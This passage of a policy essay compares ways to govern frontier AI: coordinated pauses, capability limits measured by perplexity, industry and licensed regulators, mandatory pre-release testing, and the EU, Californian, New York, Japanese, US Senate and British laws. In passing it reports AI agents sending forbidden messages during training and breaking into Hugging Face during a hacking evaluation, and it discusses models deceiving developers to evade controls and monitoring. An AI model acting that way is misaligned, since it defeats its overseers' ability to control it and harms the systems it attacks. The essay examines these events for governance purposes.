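The threshold for a pause has to be high. The better test described earlier detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If six companies each used it on a new model every two months, and one model in ten were dangerous, the industry would pause four or five times a year, and one or two of those pauses would be false alarms. Developers would soon leave such a scheme. Alaga and Schuett want pauses only in rare cases, but they do not propose a threshold or say how alike two models must be to count as "similar".

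A developer that is behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, and one that is ahead might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors. A single auditor using the same tests for everyone would make it harder for either to exploit a pause. Developers could also keep improving their training methods during a pause, then apply all the improvements at once when it ends. Restricting only large training runs would not prevent that, so a pause also has to slow research into new capabilities.

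### The problem with competition law

An agreement between competitors to stop work closely resembles a cartel. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that US courts may not accept the public benefit of a pause as a defence.

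They suggest several ways round the problem. Each company could promise independently to pause, without discussing the promise with its rivals. An auditor or regulator could tell the other companies about a failed test, so that the companies never spoke to each other about it and shared no commercially sensitive details. Companies should not retaliate against developers that stay out, and should not agree limits on prices or output from which they would profit. The last condition is awkward because a pause in releases does limit output, and a company with a popular model already on sale might profit from the pause.

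Competition law therefore seems to obstruct cooperation more than it obstructs the threat of punishment that sustains it. In the repeated game, a laboratory punishes a breach by returning to Fast, which a competition authority would see as ordinary competition. Alaga and Schuett did not attempt a full legal analysis. They recommend that developers consult the authorities first, and note that other industries have received exemptions on matters of public importance. OpenAI, in its blueprint, likewise asks for legal certainty that developers may share information about threats, incidents and evaluation methods.

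### The proposal for limits on capability

Axios reports that Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June 2026. Soon afterwards, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a July statement by employees asking the US government to help build the tools for such a slowdown.

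On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an agreement to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

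OpenAI suggests setting a limit on capability in terms of perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Most language models first learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability pᵢ at each of N steps, its loss is the average of −ln pᵢ, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a value that no developer's model may go below. Developers would all have to measure their models on the same text and in the same units.

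Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also avoids the problem of elicitation, because a tester can measure how well a model predicts text without clever prompts or the developer's best settings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to counting computing power, since developers keep getting more from the same amount of computing.

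Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but listed three drawbacks. The first is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

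Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. An auditor could confirm that the reported loss was accurate without learning that the company had deliberately made it worse. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

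He would keep loss as one measure and also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The three added measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, but they bring back the problem of elicitation, because a tester can underestimate each of them.

A better measure would still leave most of the agreement's terms undecided. Constantin notes that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since an agreed measure has to come before an agreed limit, but the proposal does not yet attach a consequence to any result. Kaplan says laboratories could adopt it individually. This fits Alaga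 and Schuett's advice on competition law, but it also means that any laboratory could withdraw alone.

So far the main effect has been that two rivals have shown each other how their AI models are progressing. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. In the race models discussed earlier, this information can intensify a race between close rivals if a small lead is decisive.

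### A standards body that becomes compulsory

By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing.

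A voluntary first stage lets the body gain experience before its mistakes can keep a product off the market. But someone has to decide that the process works well enough to move to the second stage, and a company that dislikes the second stage has a reason to make the first one inconclusive. Until the second stage begins, the body would depend on companies' consent as much as CAISI does now. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the science of assessment is unsettled, which makes it risky to base a market ban on a score.

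The proposed solution is to set the terms at the start. Companies would commit both money and access for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Industry money would pay for shared testing equipment but never for writing the standards. The body would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model, and state plainly that its early results were provisional. Before its first alarming result, it would also need a plan for handling secrets, with public ratings, confidential findings for the company and classified details for officials. A body that held unreleased models from every frontier company would be an obvious target for spies.

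These terms would reduce the opportunity to stall, although accepting them would still be voluntary for companies. Congress could set a date for the second stage in advance, which would give developers a reason to help improve the tests.

### A supervised industry body

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. FINRA makes binding rules for more than 3,000 firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. Brokerage firms must join it to trade securities. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar a member, which can appeal to FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

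Thomas proposes that Congress create a similar arrangement for AI. Membership would be compulsory from the first day for companies above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending. The industry's Frontier Model Forum would write the rules, and a new government agency would approve them and have the final say on enforcement. Small changes, such as an updated benchmark, could take effect immediately, but the agency could suspend them. If a model scored above a threshold for biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. A developer that released the model without completing them could face a fine and the suspension of its model.

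This removes the temptation to be the only Fast laboratory more directly than publicity does, because every American rival faces the same rule and penalty. A statute would also settle the competition-law problem. But the companies would be helping to write their own rules, and there might be only a dozen of them, each with far more political influence than a typical broker. Thomas replies that they already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process with public comment and independent directors would at least make that influence visible. He adds that an agency can watch a dozen companies more closely than the thousands among which Bernie Madoff hid his fraud.

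The reply is only partly convincing, because a supervisor can monitor a dozen companies closely and still depend on them for its knowledge of the technology. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, yet Nguyen and colleagues report continuing concern that the public governors drift from the public's priorities as their own interests change. Much therefore depends on whether the supervising agency has enough expertise of its own to reject a weak rule.

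### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private firms do the technical work instead of government or the developers. In what they call a regulatory market, the government sets outcomes and licenses firms to achieve them. It might require, for example, that an AI model not make it easier for a terrorist to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. Several licensed firms would compete to devise tests and rules that meet this requirement, and each developer would choose one and follow its rules. The scheme relies on compulsion because the law would require developers to hire a licensed firm and the government could withdraw a firm's licence.

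Governments that lack the technical knowledge to write rules tend to leave them to industry. Hadfield objects that private companies then decide how much risk the public should bear. A regulatory market would return that decision to government and let specialists work out the methods.

Thomas objects that the government would have to run its own tests to check whether a licensed firm's tests were valid, and so would repeat the firm's work. Hadfield's design is meant to avoid this by having the government check only outcomes and requiring firms to keep showing that their methods achieve them. This is plausible for self-driving cars, where accidents are frequent enough to count, but much less so for catastrophes. A licensed firm whose methods allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year would probably have no disasters for decades, and neither would a firm with a tenth of that risk. For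 such risks the government would have to judge the methods themselves, though it could check a sample of the work instead of repeating all of it.

California's optional designation for verification organisations resembles the licensing half of this idea, without the duty to hire a licensed firm.

### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model's release. The developer would make the final decision, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. These requirements would close two gaps in the present arrangement, in which a company can decline a test and can keep the results confidential.

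Khan finds that the "mandatory" testing in OpenAI's blueprint comes close to being advisory. A developer could receive a warning that its model might help cause a catastrophe, publish it and release the model the same day. Holding the developer liable afterward would not undo the damage. The blueprint would also let developers release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, which would weaken the requirement most when CAISI was busiest. If six companies each released a new model every two months and every model needed a 30-day test, CAISI would need three teams working all year. With two teams, about a dozen of the 36 models would be released untested. OpenAI would reduce the load by covering only the most capable systems and exempting minor updates.

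The design avoids giving one government office the power to censor a product, which Khan accepts is a legitimate aim. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June showed how arbitrary such a power can be. A missed deadline is easier to fix than arbitrary use of that power. Khan suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission, so that the developer would still make the decision but would have a test result to consider.

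The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override these laws quickly, while the federal methods might take years to build. In the meantime, developers would not have to follow California's disclosure law, which is already in force, and CAISI would not be ready to test their models.

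## Comparing these arrangements with binding law

The California law that OpenAI's blueprint would override is one of several binding laws on frontier AI. The European Union, New York and Japan have passed others, and the laws differ greatly in what they require. A developer that ignores Japan's law faces no penalty, whereas one that ignores the EU's may have to withdraw its model and pay 3% of its worldwide turnover.

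### Four laws

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Each company must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The developer of such a model must test it, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents.

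A code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, details how AI developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and a company that does not sign can show in another way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Under the safety and security chapter, a company must write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. It must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

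These duties began on 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for a year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but not these powers. The amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI products built by the developer of the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. ChatGPT is one such product.

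California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not give the state access to any model.

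New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it close to California's law. The act allows only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Japan's AI law of May 2025 is mainly a plan to encourage AI research and adoption. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's AI policies, and the government can issue guidance and investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights. Because the law has no penalties, it does little more than give officials a legal basis for advice.

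| | US voluntary arrangements | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Japan's AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that agree to take part | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California | Businesses that develop or use AI |
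| What they must disclose | Whatever they agree to | Training summary to the public; documents and incidents to officials | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, internal risks | Safety framework, model reports, incidents | Nothing specific |
| Who may test | CAISI and the NSA, with consent; auditors the company hires | The developer must; the AI Office may | The developer | The developer | Nobody has a right to |
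| Who may stop a release | The developer | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Largest penalty | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Time to report an incident | No legal deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | No deadline |
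| Enforcement by December 2026 | Auditors due by 31 December | Powers four months old | In force for eleven months | Not yet in force | Guidance only |

Only the EU's law lets officials test a model against its developer's wishes or take it off the market. The two state laws require developers to disclose information, so they resemble a well-run voluntary scheme more than the licensing of medicines. None of the four laws has been in force long enough to show how it works when a company resists. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, so it is evidently willing to go to court, but the case has barely begun.

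### What compulsion adds

A law applies even to companies that don't want to take part. Meta declined to sign the EU's code but still has to obey the Act. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, and no one had the power to enforce it. If one of Mistral's models now counts as having systemic risk, the AI Office can demand the same kind of document and fine the company for withholding it.

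A law can also guarantee access to evidence. OpenAI decided which parts of the Hugging Face incident METR and Redwood could study, and it excluded its own response. A regulator with the AI Office's powers could ask for the missing records. The history of the National Transportation Safety Board suggests that such access matters, since evidence is the only thing the board can compel. The AI Office has a similar legal right, but it still needs staff who can interpret the records it receives.

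The strongest argument for a binding rule is probably that it gives every company the same costs. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company that bears this cost alone must charge more or earn less than its rivals, but if all of them must monitor their models to the same standard, none loses customers by doing so.

Penalties deter violations only if they make breaking the rule unprofitable, and the present ones are mostly too small. Suppose a company can gain $1 billion by skipping some tests and has a one in four chance of getting caught. The fine would have to be at least $4 billion to make skipping them unprofitable. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in turnover could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion, which would be enough only if the chance of getting caught were at least two in three. The threat of losing the whole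 European market may worry such a company more than the fine.

### What compulsion costs

Legal thresholds based on training computation can miss capable models. This computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, or piece of text, times the number of tokens it is trained on. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, although V3 competed with leading American models of the time. The European Commission can add such a model to its list individually, whereas California would have to change its law.

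California's definition of an incident has a similar weakness. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to get round controls also counts if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and they were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking abilities. A company could argue that it had no duty to report such an event.

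One remedy is to define a frontier model by what it can do. An earlier bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. This definition would not go out of date as training becomes more efficient. But a developer can calculate how much computation training will use before it begins, whereas it may not know a model's abilities until somebody has tested the model thoroughly. The developer and the regulator may then disagree about the result.

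The EU's AI Act shows how far a law can lag behind the technology. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and the draft contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The AI Office could not enforce those rules until more than five years after the proposal.

Late technical standards can cause further delay. The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Omnibus therefore postponed most of these rules to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms.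 Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the proposal to 19 November 2025 and its entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. During those eight months, companies did not know for certain which date to prepare for.

Companies can also influence what a law requires. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Technology companies lobbied against it, and the amended act has no such ban and a maximum fine of $3 million. This looks like a success for the industry, though Governor Hochul also had a respectable reason to want the same rules as California. Voluntary schemes don't avoid this problem, because the companies usually write them.

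A company can obey a disclosure law and still be dangerous. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards but does not set their level, so a framework with lenient thresholds can satisfy it. Responsible Care similarly allowed chemical companies to choose their own targets. Unlike Responsible Care, SB 53 allows the state to punish a developer that makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its published framework.

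### When voluntary practice becomes law

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents in 2023, became a promise in Seoul in 2024 and a legal duty in California in 2026. Most of the companies covered by SB 53 had published a framework before the law took effect. For them, the law mainly added incident reports, summaries about internal models, protection for employees and a penalty for breaking their own rules.

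SB 53 did little to stop companies from weakening their own safety frameworks. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Seoul commitments already included explaining such changes. In February 2026, with SB 53 in force, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause and still comply by publishing the change and its explanation.

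The EU's code requires more than most companies were doing. Wang and colleagues found only two companies that could show they shared non-public information with the US government. Under the code, every signatory of the safety chapter has to send the AI Office its framework and its reports on risky models. Companies are also now normally expected to allow outside evaluation, which used to be a favour.

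Turning promises into law may make companies more careful about what they promise, because a developer that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to include only the legal minimum. OpenAI already describes how it meets legal requirements in a separate document from its Preparedness Framework. This may only be a way to keep the documents organized, but it may also prevent regulators from enforcing the company's stricter promises. A legislator who wants companies to keep experimenting with such promises might accept that.

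### A simulated market with a regulator

A simulation could in principle let researchers try advice first, then sanctions, and compare the results, which they cannot do in real markets. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with six fictional developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing about a month. Language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules determine them in others.

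Each developer has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and safety, and divides its budget between research, safety and product work. The regulator sees only public information. It can seek a voluntary commitment, publish advice, require disclosure, commission an audit or impose a sanction. It also has two further measures for emergencies and for open-weight models. An audit makes the developer's research 15% less efficient for three rounds, and a sanction also cuts its funding by a tenth.

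However, every run that Dave and colleagues report has the same regulator, whose audits cannot block a release, so they did not compare these measures. They varied whether the evaluator kept its tests secret. They then measured the gap between a developer's score on a test and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resemble what the test measures. When all 13 tests went from public to private, the gap shrank on ten and widened on three. It widened on the same three in all ten runs with language models.

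A private test may reward slightly different abilities from the public one. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for reasoning and 0.6 for medical knowledge. A public test that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35 would score it 0.67. A private version that weights knowledge at 0.45 and reasoning at 0.55 would score it 0.71, although the model is no more useful to a doctor. In the simulation, developers had concentrated on reasoning because most tests rewarded it, so the private medical test gave their models inflated scores. A law that requires secret tests, to stop companies training models for the test, would therefore also need someone to check that the secret tests measure the right abilities.

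The simulation offers little evidence about how advice compares with sanctions. In one example run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round after a critical incident, and the regulator didn't commission an audit until five rounds later. But Dave and colleagues chose how strongly customers react to incidents and how much an audit hurts a company, so the run is weak evidence that customers discipline companies faster than officials do. Even a full comparison of advice with sanctions would partly reflect those choices. The simulation also leaves out companies' internal safety tests and any new developers entering the market. Dave and colleagues describe it as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction of any real market. They say it could later be used to study whether audits can enforce voluntary safety commitments.

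### The case for federal standards

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in August 2026, makes the most detailed recent argument for the United States to go beyond disclosure. Its proposal would apply to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a framework covering five dangers: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; hacking; the automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation; and models acting outside human control.

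A regulator would set and regularly update minimum standards for the frameworks. It could change the technical requirements but never lower the level of protection. Government examiners would check whether each company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private auditors might later take over some of the compliance checks, but judging whether a framework was good enough would always remain the government's job.

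The companies would also report confidentially every quarter on how much of their AI research AI was doing. They would give figures that an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person had reviewed. They would have to report any major change within four business days. These reports could warn officials that a decisive lead was getting closer, without showing rivals how close.

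In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days without any such test.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that companies have no real standards if they can define safety for themselves and change the definition at will. It regards the state laws as necessary steps that do not guarantee an adequate framework. It also points out that the Trump administration already blocks releases based on unspecified criteria. This is perhaps its best argument to people who dislike regulation, because it means that without a statute, officials use their own discretion and face fewer limits.

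A companion piece, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, follows a fictional company called Unicorn AI through a year under these rules. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and government testers get 30 days with a version that has no safeguards. They find that the model's hacking abilities exceed a threshold, though Unicorn's own tests had put them just below it. Unicorn then has seven days to submit a plan for fixing the problem, and its own framework forbids using the model in the meantime. The story shows how the parts should fit together, but it is fiction, written with competent testers and a company that complies.

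Staffing is the most practical objection. In the story, a resident team of 10 to 12 examiners works inside Unicorn, the twelfth company covered. If all twelve companies had such a team, the government would need 120 to 144 examiners. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $36 million to $43 million a year, not counting the cost of testing models. That is more than twice CAISI's whole budget. It is a small sum for the federal government, but CAISI has had trouble getting even much smaller amounts.

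The timetable would also be tight. Every new model would need one evaluation before internal use and another before release. If each took 30 days, the two would take 60 days in total, which is about how often leading developers release a new model. Some of the work could overlap, but a company would still notice the delay.

If the regulator mistakenly makes a standard too strict, the rule against lowering protection could keep it in place because nobody can prove that relaxing it is safe. The whole scheme expires after nine years, which limits this problem somewhat, though nine years is a very long time in AI.

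The scheme might also start testing too late, because in the story the government does not evaluate models during training. OpenAI's agents were already exchanging forbidden messages during training in late May, weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Resident examiners might have heard about the messages, and the emergency power covers development, but both safeguards would depend on somebody recognising the danger.

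### The bill blocked in the Senate

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, sought unanimous consent to pass a binding law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Unanimous consent passes a bill without a vote, but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

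The bill described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Trump's June order allows access for at most 30 days, and only if the developer agrees. Under the bill, companies would ordinarily have 30 days to report an incident, which is longer than California allows, but only 72 hours if there were an imminent threat to national security.

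Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Cruz replied that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, warned against legislating hastily, and described AI as a race with China.

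The worry about unchecked officials is reasonable after the events of June, but judicial review of the kind ARI proposes would address much of it. The argument about China is harder to assess. CAISI has estimated that the best open Chinese models are four to eight months behind the American frontier, so a 45-day wait could use up a noticeable part of the lead. But developers would keep working during the wait, and many already spend weeks testing a finished model.

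One objection does not show that most senators opposed the bill. Cruz himself says he is working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, has called for mandatory testing before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the bipartisan negotiations had stalled by the end of the month.

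Proposals made since the midterm elections go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would place government testers inside companies and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

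Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest but point out that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the main rules would begin in the second half of 2028. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately, so for over a year the government could stop a model without having the testing system meant to inform that decision. Until then, testing would have to rely on CAISI's voluntary agreements.

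### Legislation in Britain

Britain planned to turn AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into law but has so far relied on its AI Safety Institute instead. In September 2024, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), the government was drafting a bill that would reportedly make these commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent public body. More than two years later, the institute has been renamed but still cannot compel a company to hand over a model.

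The Tony Blair Institute supported a narrow law on frontier AI but warned that not all of the Seoul commitments would translate easily into legal duties. For example, a court would have no fixed standard for judging a promise to keep risks below a threshold that each company chooses. The institute advised leaving technical details to expert bodies so that ministers could update those details without a new act.

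It also argued that the AI Safety Institute should not become the regulator, because companies trusted it as an independent technical body and would be more guarded with an enforcer. The Atlantic Council made a similar point about CAISI after the June export controls. Separating the tester from the enforcer would only partly protect that trust, because companies would know the tester's findings could reach the enforcer. But it would let the institute keep publishing research and advising other regulators without having to defend that work in court.

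Some of the paper's reasons for patience look weaker now. It argued in 2024 that current models posed limited risks to cyber, biological and national security, so a restrictive approach was not justified. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. A British law could make access for testing a condition of selling a model in the country, as the EU's does. But a developer that disliked the condition might release its models late in Britain or not at all, because it would lose less revenue there than in the EU's much larger market.
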